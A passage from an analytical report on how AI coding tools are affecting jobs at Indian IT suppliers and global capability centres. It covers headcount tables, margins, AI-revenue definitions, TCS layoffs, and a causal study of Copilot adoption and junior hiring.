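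New graduates gain much less. They make up 16% of the hires GCCs expect in FY27, and TeamLease Digital says mid-level and senior people took more than 77% of GCC jobs in FY26, up from 60% in 2023. GCCs therefore depend on suppliers to train many of the people they later recruit. If suppliers hire fewer new graduates, GCCs will eventually have fewer experienced engineers to choose from.

**AI can cut GCC jobs too.** A GCC's engineers use the same tools as a supplier's. KPMG, which advises companies on running these centres, estimates in *What happens when AI fulfils the promise your GCC was built on* (2026) that a GCC could do its present work with 25–35% fewer people within three years and 55–65% fewer within five to ten. It calls the longer-term figures deliberately illustrative. In one example, a 20,000-person centre shrinks to 13,000–15,000 by the third year. A 1,000-person centre would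 shrink only to about 800, because companies often build small centres lean from the start.

With a 25–35% cut over three years, the centres' workload would have to grow by 10–15% a year to keep staff numbers level. Nambiar says GCCs have grown by about 7–8% a year, so on KPMG's figures total GCC employment would start to fall. KPMG's figures are higher than the savings measured so far on most company codebases, but many GCC staff do finance and other office work, some of which AI may automate faster than software maintenance.

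Job cuts have been small so far. The Mainstream's *AI-driven shifts reshape hiring trends in India's GCC ecosystem* puts layoffs at up to 6,000 in a year when GCCs added more than 150,000 jobs. Business Today's *AI changes the GCC playbook in India* (2026) reported in September that up to 30,000 roles could be cut, about 1.3% of the workforce.

KPMG also thinks companies are unlikely to close their most important Indian centres and bring the smaller teams home, because India will have more people with experience of running AI in large companies. KPMG has an interest in that conclusion, but the pay gap supports it. A company saves less by closing a centre of 7,000 people than one of 20,000, and the people who remain after the cuts are the hardest to replace.

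### Selling centres back to suppliers

Some jobs may move in the other direction. Nomura expects large companies to sell GCCs to IT services firms over the next 12 to 24 months to recover their capital and improve returns, according to Webindia123. Citigroup made a similar sale in 2008, when it sold its Indian back-office business to TCS for about $505 million and contracted to buy $2.5 billion of services from TCS over nine and a half years.

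Such a deal appeals to the supplier while AI is shrinking revenue from existing work, because it brings a client, a multi-year contract and thousands of trained staff at once. The supplier's headcount and revenue jump, but India gains no jobs, because the same people do the same work for a new employer. Anyone using supplier headcount to judge the effects of AI should subtract these transfers.

The staff may do worse because the seller usually wants a lower bill and the buyer has to make a profit on the contract, which puts pressure on both the 20% pay premium and the size of the team. Nomura's forecast may also not come true, and GCCs are still opening much faster than companies are selling them. Many of the newest are very small and were set up without a supplier's help. Business Standard's *Coming up independently, nano GCCs make their mark in global industry* (2026) says that the number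 of such centres has risen consistently for several years.

### Mid-sized suppliers

Between April and June 2026, dollar revenue grew 16% from a year earlier at Persistent Systems and by about a third at Coforge, both mid-sized Indian companies. It grew 1–3% at the larger TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Phil Fersht, head of the research firm HFS, told Reuters that smaller suppliers win work because they send senior people quickly and are flexible on price. A large workforce used to reassure clients that a supplier could handle a big contract, but it matters less now that a small team with AI agents can do more of the work.

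Persistent's growth looks mostly organic. Its revenue reached $452.4 million in that quarter, according to Persistent Systems' *Persistent Achieves $452.4M Revenue in Q1 FY27 with 16.1% YoY Growth* (2026), and it agreed to buy Nagarro, a German IT company, only after the quarter ended. Growth rose to 20% in July to September, when revenue was $487.6 million, Persistent Systems reported in October. The $35 million increase between the two quarters is far too small to include a full quarter of Nagarro, whose revenue is around €1 billion a year. From the end of 2026, though, the acquisition will make Persistent's headline growth a poor guide to new work.

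Much of Coforge's one-third increase in revenue could come from an acquisition, depending on when the purchase closed. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Encora, an American software engineering company with revenue of roughly $600 million a year, or $150 million a quarter. Coforge's own revenue was about $440 million in April to June 2025, and a third of that is also close to $150 million.

The large firms' growth also includes acquisitions. Anand Rathi, an Indian broker, found that nearly every large company added acquisitions or capital spending to its organic growth in the June quarter (ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) lists deals by Wipro, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree). It also found that the median company grew only about 0.35% from the previous quarter at constant exchange rates. Persistent would still be well ahead if only organic growth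 were compared, but the evidence for Coforge is too thin to tell.

The growth has brought few jobs by industry standards. Persistent employed roughly 25,000 people in mid-2025 and would have added about 4,000 in a year if its staff had grown as fast as its revenue. Its extra revenue of about $250 million a year would be a 1.2% rise at Cognizant.

Much of that revenue probably came from other suppliers. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) also describes clients reopening contracts early, and each reopened contract gives a challenger a chance to bid. Persistent's clients ask for price cuts of 25–30%. If it wins a contract from a larger rival at that discount, it has to do the job with fewer people or accept a lower margin. *Persistent Systems Q1 Profit Falls 8.7% to Rs 483 Cr* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company's operating margin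 fell by 2.8 percentage points in a single quarter, to 13.5%. Pay rises and deal costs can also reduce margins, so one quarter doesn't prove that the company is cutting prices to grow.

### AI companies and software makers

OpenAI and Anthropic employ "forward-deployed" engineers, who work inside a client's business and build systems around the AI company's model. In May 2026 both companies backed new services ventures to do this on a larger scale. Anthropic backed its venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. These ventures compete for the AI integration work that Indian suppliers hope will replace their shrinking maintenance revenue. They are still tiny compared with Cognizant, which has 356,700 staff.

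The same AI companies also need the suppliers. In February 2026 Infosys and Anthropic announced a partnership to build AI agents, starting with telephone companies, and OpenAI announced one with the Tata group, the owner of TCS, that covers data centres and the use of ChatGPT by Tata staff. An AI company earns most of its money when clients use its models, so it gains from having many firms install them. Services would also be less profitable for it than software investors expect, as Cognizant's operating margin of about 16% suggests. Most likely, AI companies will take the most prominent early projects, while the suppliers connect the models to old systems and keep everything running.

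Software makers such as SAP and Salesforce have their own consultants but leave most of the set-up to partners, including the Indian firms. That could change if AI agents become able to configure the software reliably, because a maker could then include set-up in the subscription and the partner would lose the work.

Nomura thinks the threat that AI will make IT services companies obsolete is overstated. It expects AI-related business to rise from about 10% of the sector's revenue to 15–20% by the end of FY28. This rising share doesn't guarantee more work, because if total revenue stayed flat, revenue from other work would fall 6–11%. Nomura does, however, expect growth to improve.

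Installation work also tends to be done near the client. TCS is increasing the number of engineers it embeds with customers to speed up their use of AI. Some of those jobs will be in London or New Jersey, and most will need more experience than a fresher has.

### Jobs, pay and location

The table shows what happens to 100 jobs at a large Indian supplier if AI saves 17.5% of the hours and the client orders the same amount of work as before. The figures are illustrative.

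| Who does the work afterwards | Jobs left | Pay | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same large supplier | About 83 | Little change | Mostly India |
| The client's existing staff, using AI | None offshore | Several times Indian pay, but few new jobs | Client's country |
| The client's GCC | About 83 | About 20% higher | India, mainly the largest cities |
| A GCC that the client later sells to a supplier | About 83 at first, then probably fewer | The 20% premium is at risk | India |
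| A mid-sized supplier | About 83, or fewer if it wins on price | Similar | Mostly India |
| An AI company or software maker | A handful | Much higher | Mostly near the client |

In the GCC row, 83 people earning 20% more take home almost exactly as much in total as the original 100, so India's wage bill hardly changes while 17 people are out of work. The gains go mainly to experienced engineers. Quess found that people with four to 12 years' experience accounted for about 55% of GCC hiring demand. Someone who would have joined the supplier as a fresher gets nothing from the higher pay.

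Among the four alternatives to the large suppliers, GCCs are by far the largest employer. In an average year they add nearly 30 times as many people as Persistent added in the past year. If GCC hiring keeps falling while the large suppliers are also cutting back, Indian engineers at those suppliers would have far fewer jobs to move to.

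## What have the firms disclosed so far?

The large suppliers are still growing, at least by total headcount. The five biggest Indian firms (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) had 16,055 more employees in September 2026 than in March, Business Standard reports. In the same six months of 2025, they added 3,097. All of the improvement came from TCS, which was recovering from layoffs. The other four together added far fewer people than a year before.

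The table covers the quarter ended September 2026. Growth is measured against the same quarter of 2025 at constant exchange rates. The growth rates and latest margins come from *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), and the Wipro headcount comes from *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Firm | Revenue growth | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier | Headcount change in the quarter |
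|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24.0% | 25.2% | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21.0% | 21.0% | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% | +6,450 |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% | –6,716 |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% | +1,928 |

Cognizant and Accenture use different financial years. Cognizant had 356,700 employees in June 2026, about as many as at the end of 2022, after dropping to 336,800 in between. Accenture, which is much larger and does a lot of consulting near its clients, increased revenue by 6% to $18.7 billion and new bookings by 4% in its latest quarter (Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026)).

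### The boom and the fall in FY24

The pandemic set off the industry's largest hiring boom. Clients rushed to move sales and services online, and suppliers hired before orders came in because their staff were leaving in record numbers. These are the companies' own counts, in thousands.

| Firm | Mar 2021 | Mar 2022 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2024 | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 489 | 592 | 615 | 602 | 608 | 593 |
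| Infosys | 260 | 314 | 343 | 317 | 324 | 332 |
| HCLTech | 169 | 209 | 226 | 227 | 223 | 227 |
| Wipro | 198 | 243 | 259 | 234 | 233 | 235 |
| Tech Mahindra | 121 | 151 | 152 | 145 | 149 | 153 |
| Total | 1,236 | 1,509 | 1,595 | 1,526 | 1,537 | 1,540 |

The five firms added about 273,000 people in the year to March 2022, a rise of 22%. Two years later they cut about 69,000, largely by not replacing people who left. Infosys and Wipro accounted for most of the cut. In September 2023, Infosys was losing 14.6% of its staff a year, or about 48,000 people, so it could shrink quickly without dismissing anyone.

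Infosys publishes more than most of its rivals, including utilisation, so its quarterly fact sheets show the sequence best.

| Quarter ended | Revenue growth | Operating margin | Utilisation, excluding trainees | Attrition | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2022 | 18.8% | 21.5% | 84% | 27.1% | 345,218 |
| Sep 2023 | 2.5% | 21.2% | 82% | 14.6% | 328,764 |
| Sep 2024 | 3.3% | 21.1% | 86% | 12.9% | 317,788 |
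| Sep 2025 | 2.9% | 21.0% | 85% | 14.3% | 331,991 |
| Jun 2026 | 2.4% | 21.1% | 85% | 13.0% | 328,062 |

Growth fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, well before coding agents came into general use in 2025, so AI can't explain the FY24 job losses. In October 2023 Infosys cut its growth forecast for the year to 1.0–2.5% (*Highest ever large and mega deal wins with TCV of $7.7 billion*, 2023). Its forecast for FY27 is 1–2%, but a forecast this low isn't by itself a sign of AI, since the 2023 forecast was similar.

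Infosys also raised utilisation from 82% to 86%, which gave it about 5% more billable work from the same people and helped it keep cutting staff in 2024 while revenue grew. It has little room to raise utilisation further.

Between September 2022 and June 2026, Infosys' quarterly revenue rose about 12% in dollars while its workforce shrank by 5%, so revenue per employee rose about 17%. Billing more of its trainees' time accounts for roughly 7 points of that. The rest comes to about 2.5% a year before adjusting for inflation and acquisitions, which is a modest gain. But revenue per employee is a poor measure of AI's effect, because a supplier that saves 12.5% of its hours and cuts its prices by 12.5% has the same revenue per employee as before. If demand stays flat, its revenue falls by 12.5% and it needs 12.5% fewer people.

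### How many people did TCS lay off?

TCS said in July 2025 that it would lay off 12,000 people, about 2% of its staff, and its headcount fell by roughly 20,000 in the next quarter (PTI's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025)), from 613,069 to 593,314. Business Standard now describes this as a decision to lay off nearly 20,000 people, but the fall in headcount also includes people who resigned or retired and were not replaced.

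TCS said it had by then dismissed about 1% of its workforce, or some 6,000 people, mostly in middle and senior jobs. People Matters, an Indian human resources magazine, reports that figure and a severance charge of ₹1,135 crore, about $130 million. The charge comes to roughly $21,600 each for 6,000 people, which is plausible for experienced staff, but only $6,500 each for 20,000 people.

Ordinary departures could account for the rest of the fall in headcount. At an attrition rate of 13.3% a year, about 20,000 people leave TCS in a normal quarter, so a hiring freeze alone would have cut the headcount by about as much as it fell. With the 6,000 dismissals included, the official figures are consistent if TCS hired about 6,000 people in those three months. If it hired many more, then more people left than the official figures can explain, and some of the resignations were probably not voluntary.

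Republic World's *TCS Reports Sharp Headcount Drop of Nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26* argues that management must have driven most of the exits, because attrition fell from 13.8% to 13.3% while headcount dropped. This is weak evidence, because the attrition rate covers twelve months and one unusual quarter changes it only a little. The article also doesn't account for reduced hiring.

TCS's headcount kept falling after the first round of layoffs, to about 582,000 in December 2025. The drop of 31,000 since June was more than two and a half times the number of layoffs announced. Headcount has since grown for three quarters in a row, to 598,056, but is still 15,000 below its level before the announcement.

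TCS called the cuts a realignment of skills and a union called them displacement, but neither description shows whether AI caused them. TCS's revenue in the September 2025 quarter was 3.3% lower than a year earlier at constant exchange rates, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. A company with falling revenue and 13% attrition would usually shrink anyway. Dismissing mid-level and senior people is more unusual, because firms normally rely on attrition to reduce headcount. The dismissals are consistent with TCS trying to restore its staffing pyramid, and also with it expecting AI to replace some of the supervision those people did.

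### Why the 16,055 overstates the recovery

TCS's headcount fell by 14,665 between April and September 2025 and rose by 13,537 in the same months of 2026. The firms' combined headcount trend looks very different without TCS.

| Net headcount addition | Apr–Sep 2025 | Apr–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | –14,665 | +13,537 |
| The other four | +17,762 | +2,518 |
| Top five | +3,097 | +16,055 |

Hiring at the other four fell by 86%. Wipro contributed most to the fall, losing 6,716 people in a single quarter. Infosys added 3,948 people over the half-year, down from 8,413 a year before. HCLTech lost 3,292 people in the June quarter and added 6,450 in the next. That was its largest quarterly gain in four years and took its headcount to a record 230,339 (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026).

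The article that reports the 16,055 also gives a lower estimate of the first-half gain, 11,000–12,000, from Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight. His estimate most likely leaves out Infosys, which reported last of the five. Without Infosys's 3,948, the total is 12,107, just above his range. The 16,055 is the better number because it matches the changes the companies reported.

Vasu's other figures also need caution. He expects a full-year gain of 30,000–40,000 people, which he calls a record low for the decade. But the five firms lost 69,000 people in FY24 and added only about 12,000 in FY25, so a gain of that size would be their best in four years. It would also be 2–2.6% of their 1.5 million staff, not the 3–4% he quotes.

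Seasonal hiring also inflates the latest headcount figures. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of Catalincs, an advisory firm, says in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that suppliers take in most of their campus recruits between July and December. Comparing September with the previous September removes this effect. On that basis, headcount grew by 0.8% at TCS, 0.2% at Infosys and 1.6% at HCLTech. Revenue grew slightly faster at all three, by 1.5–2.8%, and part of that growth came from acquisitions. Ramamoorthy sees "no material evidence" so far that AI has changed how these companies operate or staff their work, and the headcounts support his view.

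Wipro's technology chief said AI had produced a productivity gain equivalent to 20,000 employees, whom the company had moved to other work, according to Free Press Journal's *Wipro AI Initiatives Boost Productivity Equivalent To 20,000 Employees, Says CTO*. That is about 8% of Wipro's staff. If clients were paying the old prices for everything those people now do, revenue should be up by about 8%, but it has grown 0.6% in a year. Most of the saving must have gone into lower prices, extra work at no charge, or filling the places of people who left, though the claim may also be too high.

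### Graduates and subcontractors

New graduates, or freshers, account for much of the recent hiring. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS made 25,000 offers to new graduates for FY27, and that 24,000 of those graduates had joined by September. (The headline misprints the net gain, which was 4,258.) TCS has therefore nearly met its target halfway through the year, and may hire few graduates in the second half unless it raises the target.

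Infosys hired 8,000 graduates in the first half of the year, a third fewer than the 12,000 it hired in the first half of FY26. To reach its target of 20,000, it would need another 12,000 by March, and it has hired that many in six months before. Wipro has the least credible plan. It hired 1,000 graduates in the first half and intends at least to match last year's 7,500, so it would need to hire at least 6,500 more while its workforce is shrinking. HCLTech hired 1,056 graduates in the June quarter and 6,136 in the September quarter.

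These four companies hired about 40,000 new graduates in six months. UnearthInsight counts 12,000–13,000 across the top five, perhaps because its figure covers a shorter period. At 13% attrition, the top five lose about 100,000 people every six months, so the four companies' 40,000 hires replace around two-fifths of them.

TCS hired 24,000 freshers but grew by only 13,537 people, so among experienced staff, about 10,500 more people left than joined. At the illustrative costs used earlier ($8,000 a year for a junior and $20,000 for a mid-level engineer), replacing 10,500 mid-level engineers with juniors would save about $126 million a year, or 0.4% of TCS's revenue. AI coding tools have not stopped TCS, the largest supplier, from hiring entry-level staff.

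The count also leaves out subcontractors, who work for the supplier but are employed by another firm. TCS used more of them in the September quarter. Samir Seksaria, the company's finance chief, told analysts that it had also invested in "a higher bench", meaning more staff waiting for a project. A supplier can need subcontractors while its own staff are idle if those staff have the wrong skills, which fits TCS's explanation that it is short of people for newer technologies. HCLTech and Infosys expect their subcontracting costs to stay stable.

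A rise in subcontracting means that TCS needs more labour than its headcount suggests, which is a mildly good sign for demand. But subcontracted work is less secure, because a supplier can drop a subcontractor at the end of a project without announcing a layoff.

### What counts as AI revenue?

TCS reported annualised AI revenue of $3.1 billion for the September quarter, more than 10% of its total. That is the quarter's AI revenue multiplied by four, so TCS earned about $775 million from AI in those three months.

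| Firm | What it reported for July–September 2026 | Approximate quarterly amount |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | $3.1 billion of annualised AI revenue | $775 million |
| Infosys | AI at 10.5% of revenue | $540 million |
| HCLTech | "Advanced AI" revenue | $219 million |
| Wipro | No comparable figure | – |

The suppliers use different labels, which probably cover different work. HCLTech's "advanced AI" sounds narrower than Infosys' "AI", and each supplier has a lot of choice about which contracts to include. It might count only projects that build an AI system for a client, or add the data work that comes first, or add any maintenance contract on which its engineers use AI agents. The last definition would eventually cover almost everything a supplier does.

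AI work can be hard to distinguish from ordinary outsourcing. In July 2026, TCS announced an $800 million "AI-led" deal to provide SKF, a Swedish bearing maker, with managed services covering infrastructure, applications, data and connectivity. Five years ago a supplier would have called most of that outsourcing. TCS doesn't say how much of such a deal it will count as AI revenue.

HCLTech says its advanced AI revenue grew 78% in a year to $219 million, which implies $123 million in the September 2025 quarter. But it reported $100 million at the time, according to Analytics India Magazine. The earlier figure may have been a round minimum, or the company may have widened its definition since. Infosys declined to give a figure that quarter. Parekh said the company tracked AI revenue internally and would share it when the time was right.

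Quarterly changes give a rough idea of how much AI revenue is old work with a new label. TCS's AI revenue rose by about $125 million between the June and September quarters, while its total revenue rose by only $18 million, to $7.642 billion (EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026)), or by about $38 million at constant exchange rates. Using the constant-rate figure, revenue that TCS doesn't classify as AI fell by about $87 million, or 1.2%.

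AI deflation, estimated at 2–4% a year, would account for $35–70 million of that. If the remaining $17–52 million is relabelled work, then 14–42% of the increase in AI revenue was not new. Infosys said in its *Outcome of the Board meeting* (2026) that AI made up 8.2% of revenue in the June quarter, and the same calculation gives a relabelled share of 11–30% for its growth since then. These are guesses with wide margins. The relabelled share would be smaller if some old work shrank because clients had less money, and larger if TCS won new business unrelated to AI.

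On these figures TCS had to find $125 million of AI work to grow by $38 million.

AI projects seem to earn better margins. Venu Lambu, who runs LTM (formerly LTIMindtree), told analysts that competition had pushed the price of traditional large deals to a point that "becomes a bit unmanageable". Companies in the sector say they want smaller, shorter AI contracts instead. These would help profits, but they don't keep thousands of people busy for five years as a large maintenance deal does.

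### Margins and the rupee

Stable margins seem to show that AI savings are making up for lower prices, and some companies say they are. HCLTech told analysts it could "very effectively offset" AI deflation, and credited its internal use of AI for part of the increase in its margin. Tech Mahindra says it is using more AI on fixed-price and outcome-based work.

The rupee's fall is a simpler explanation. Infosys published its September 2025 quarter results in both currencies, at an implied rate of about 87.6 rupees to the dollar. The implied rate in TCS's results a year later was about 95.8, so the rupee lost roughly 8.5% of its value. If margins respond to the rupee as Cognizant's do, this would have added about 1.4 percentage points to them in a year, before hedging. The effect would probably have been larger at the Indian firms, which pay a larger share of their costs in rupees.

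TCS's margin fell by 1.2 points in that time. Without the weaker rupee it would have fallen by at least 2.6, unless currency hedges have delayed part of the benefit. Infosys' margin would have fallen by 1.4 points instead of staying level, and HCLTech's would also have slipped. Only Tech Mahindra's improved by much more than the currency can explain. Pay rises used up some of the currency gain, as did TCS's extra unassigned staff and subcontractors, so lower prices are not the only reason margins were weak. Still, the margins don't support the idea that suppliers are keeping most of what AI saves them.

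Exchange-rate changes also distort the growth figures in the Indian press. Wipro's revenue rose 9% from a year earlier in rupees but 0.3% in dollars (IANS, *Wipro Q2 net profit falls to Rs 3,200 crore*, 2026). HCLTech's rose 11.5% in rupees but 2.6% at constant exchange rates.

Some of the discounts that look like AI deflation may be due to a weaker rupee. In the earlier example, a supplier charges $25 an hour and its staff cost $10. If the rupee falls by 8.5%, the staff cost $9.15, and the supplier can cut its price by 3.4% and still make the same profit per hour. That is about a quarter of the 12.5-point discount that AI seems to have added.

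One-off charges further complicate the comparison. Infosys set aside $143 million for India's new labour codes in the December 2025 quarter, according to its *Strong Q3 Performance*. This was about 2.8% of the quarter's revenue, and the adjusted margin that most reports quote excludes it. TCS also reported its severance costs separately.

### How much of the slowdown is AI?

Acquisitions hide how weak growth has become. Kotak estimated in October that companies Infosys had bought would add 1.7 percentage points to its FY27 revenue growth. Infosys now forecasts total growth of 1–2%, so on that estimate its existing business would grow by at most 0.3% and might shrink by 0.7%. The French bank BNP Paribas reviewed the results of 15 Indian suppliers and found that organic growth is likely to be lower in FY27 than in FY26, with acquisitions partly filling the gap, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results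 beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The bank says the companies' cuts to their headline forecasts looked modest, but the organic cuts were sharper.

Acquisitions inflate headcount too without creating jobs, just as buying a client's GCC does.

**Weak client spending** is the companies' preferred explanation. The Indian broker Motilal Oswal blames economic pressure, higher interest rates and geopolitics, as well as AI, for clients' reluctance to start optional projects. Results by industry partly support this. In the June quarter, revenue from consumer businesses fell 1.2% at TCS, and revenue from retailers fell 1.8% at Infosys. Banks and insurers were the strongest large customer group in the September quarter, with growth of 7.1% at HCLTech, 4.6% at Tech Mahindra and 3.9% at TCS.

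If AI were the main drag on IT spending, the effect should appear first at banks, which buy a lot of custom software, adopted coding agents early and, at least at Cognizant, pay by the hour more than other clients do. Bank spending is growing anyway, which suggests that retailers' IT spending depends more on shoppers' budgets than on coding agents. Banks may also be buying more software as it gets cheaper, though one good quarter doesn't establish that.

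Some of the growth came from work that isn't offshore. TCS's revenue from customers in India grew 22.9% in the June quarter. India brings in about 6% of TCS's revenue, but it accounted for 1.3 of the company's 3.2 percentage points of growth. The rest of the business grew about 2%.

Geopolitics has little direct effect, since the Middle East and Africa together provide 2.5% of TCS's revenue. It has a larger effect by making clients elsewhere cautious, but nobody has a good way to measure that separately from the effect of a weak economy.

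**US visa costs** affect where people work more than how much work there is. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the usual route for bringing Indian engineers to American offices. In the earlier example, an engineer at the client's site brings in about $7,400 a year more than they cost, so the fee would take more than 13 years to earn back. A supplier will instead hire locally, use a subcontractor or do the job from India. Moving the job to India raises Indian employment but lowers reported revenue. Infosys' onsite share of effort fell from 23.6% to 22.8% in the year to June 2026, but it was already falling before the fee. Seksaria said visa costs were only part of the reason for TCS's extra subcontractors, whose numbers also rose in India.

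The timing of Infosys' slowdown helps to separate these causes. Growth fell from 18.8% to 2.5% in the year to September 2023, when pandemic spending ended, interest rates were rising and coding agents did not yet exist as products. It held at around 3% until late 2025 and had fallen to 1.5% by the September 2026 quarter. If acquisitions contributed as much as Kotak expects for the full year, organic growth that quarter was about zero.

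AI could plausibly explain only the second drop, of about 3 points, which falls within the 2–4% range of estimates for AI deflation. The visa fee and a weaker economy came in the same months, so AI probably accounts for most of that drop but not all of it. In October 2025, before the second drop, Infosys told analysts that volumes were soft and that most of its growth came from earning more for each unit of work (Infosys).

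Suppliers now expect demand to recover in FY28, according to BNP Paribas, as work begins on the large deals they have already signed. If weak client spending is the main problem, organic growth should then return to about the 3% that Infosys achieved between 2023 and 2025. If growth stays near zero even as the economy improves, that would suggest AI is holding it down.

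## Which workers are losing out, according to labour data and causal studies?

The clearest losses so far are among new graduates looking for coding jobs. Companies that adopt AI coding tools hire fewer graduates but mostly keep their existing engineers. The evidence on mid-career staff is thinner, and the best causal study does not cover Indian suppliers.

Company headcounts can't show which workers are losing out, because a supplier that hires 100 graduates while 100 experienced engineers leave reports no change. Comparing hiring before and after AI coding tools arrived is also of limited use, because suppliers' growth collapsed in 2022 and 2023 for other reasons. A causal study needs some companies to have adopted the tools earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

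### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such a reason in the way large companies buy software. They studied 5,414 multinationals that were already paying GitHub to manage their code when it launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023. Each company's lawyers, security staff and buyers reviewed its GitHub contract about once a year. A company with a review in February 2023 could consider Copilot then, while one with a review in November had to wait or start a separate purchase. GitHub had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale, so the dates should be unrelated to how many engineers each company planned to hire.

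The companies are headquartered in the Americas or Europe and employ an average of 8,284 people, 823 of them in technical jobs. The hiring data cover January 2021 to June 2025 and come from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, mostly from LinkedIn. Raymond works at MIT and Dillon at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

A year after its review, a company was 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff. The 95% interval for that fall runs from 0.4% to 14%. The 7.6% is an average that includes many companies for which the review made no difference, because they had already bought Copilot or still didn't want it. To estimate the effect at companies that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption. In their quarterly data, with hiring in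 logarithms, this gives:

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

This equals a 29% fall in technical hiring, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. The 29% is a rough estimate because its interval is very wide, from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% is better evidence that hiring fell.

Departures did not rise detectably, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, which is also too small a change to distinguish from zero. Job advertisements fell by 14%, but each stayed open about as long as before, which suggests the companies wanted fewer people and were not simply struggling to find them.

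Raymond and Dillon also checked whether contract reviews usually come with hiring cuts. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after its launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants.

Technical hiring across all these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, coincidentally the same figure as the effect of Copilot. Copilot explains 10% of that fall under the most cautious assumptions, and 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as those that adopted because of a review. So about half or more of the fall had other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring in the pandemic.

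### Juniors in coding jobs

The companies did not cut all junior hiring. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on job descriptions from before Copilot. The share was 47% for software engineers, 22% for testers and 7% for systems engineers. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting Copilot on quarterly hiring.

| Group | Change in hiring | 95% interval |
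|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | –29% | –61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | –40% | –72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | –15% | –56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | –22% to +122% |

Every interval in the table includes zero, though the one for juniors only just does. The evidence is stronger when the researchers compare juniors with each other. A year after a review, junior hiring in the four roles with the most coding had fallen by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. The losses were among juniors in coding roles, and neither being junior nor being in a coding role predicted a fall by itself.

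Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cuts this to 52%. Their explanation is that a junior programmer's job consists largely of separate tasks that a manager can specify, hand over and check easily. An experienced engineer's job combines coding with design decisions and responsibility for the result, which makes the coding harder to split off.

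Companies kept hiring experienced software engineers but became choosier. The new hires had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a postgraduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. External hiring of experienced engineers fell by 13%, while internal moves did not change detectably.

These changes happened with autocomplete and chat tools. The data end in June 2025, when coding agents were only a few months old, and agents can do more of the work of experienced staff than those earlier tools could.

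### Are the multinationals moving work to India?

AI could help or hurt offshore workers. It can explain an unfamiliar codebase to an engineer in Pune who can't walk over to the person who wrote it, which would make offshore staff more useful. But companies tend to send offshore the work that is easiest to specify, which may also be the easiest to automate.

Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift offshore among the 4,509 companies that already had staff in India. A year after a review, technical hiring in India had fallen by an estimated 6% or so (−0.060 in logarithms, with a standard error of 0.189), and hiring in the home country had fallen by about 3%. They therefore found no sign of a shift offshore, but the 95% confidence interval for India runs from a 35% fall to a 36% rise, so they could easily have missed a large one. The estimate is imprecise because most of these companies rarely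 hire in India. They recruited at least one technical worker there in only 27.5% of quarters, compared with 87% at home.

These figures also cover only the multinationals' own Indian offices, which are mostly GCCs. The study excludes companies with headquarters in Asia because Revelio's data are weaker there, which leaves out TCS, Infosys and the other Indian suppliers. If a bank adopts Copilot and then cuts its contract with a supplier in Chennai, the study does not count the jobs lost at that supplier.

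### What Indian firms told ICRIER

The ICRIER survey of Indian IT firms does cover the suppliers, but it can't establish cause and effect. Interviewers approached about 6,500 people at IT companies in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, and 651 people at 620 companies responded. ICRIER conducted 72% of the interviews in person.

Among respondents, 65% said AI had reduced the number of people they were hiring and 24% said it had increased it. A separate question, which did not mention AI, covered changes in employment at each level over the previous 24 months.

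| Level | Firms reporting a fall | No change | Firms reporting a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 42% |

At senior level, 82% of firms reported no change. Among firms with revenue of ₹500 crore (about $52 million) or more, 20% reported a rise in entry-level jobs, the lowest share of any revenue group, and 60% reported a fall.

These are percentages of firms, and the firms reported only the direction of change. A company with 80 staff that hired two more graduates cancels out one with 50,000 staff that hired 5,000 fewer. Half the firms had 500 employees or fewer, and only 14% had more than 10,000, so the survey is weak evidence of how many jobs were lost.

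When ICRIER asked which traditional roles or skills the industry was phasing out, 227 of the roughly 595 usable answers (38%) mentioned data entry and clerical work. Manual testing had 105 mentions, entry-level programming 95, graphic design and routine content 73, and customer support 60. ICRIER reports the data entry figure as 32% of respondents, but that is its share of all mentions. Respondents were describing the industry, not their own companies, so some may have been repeating what they had read.

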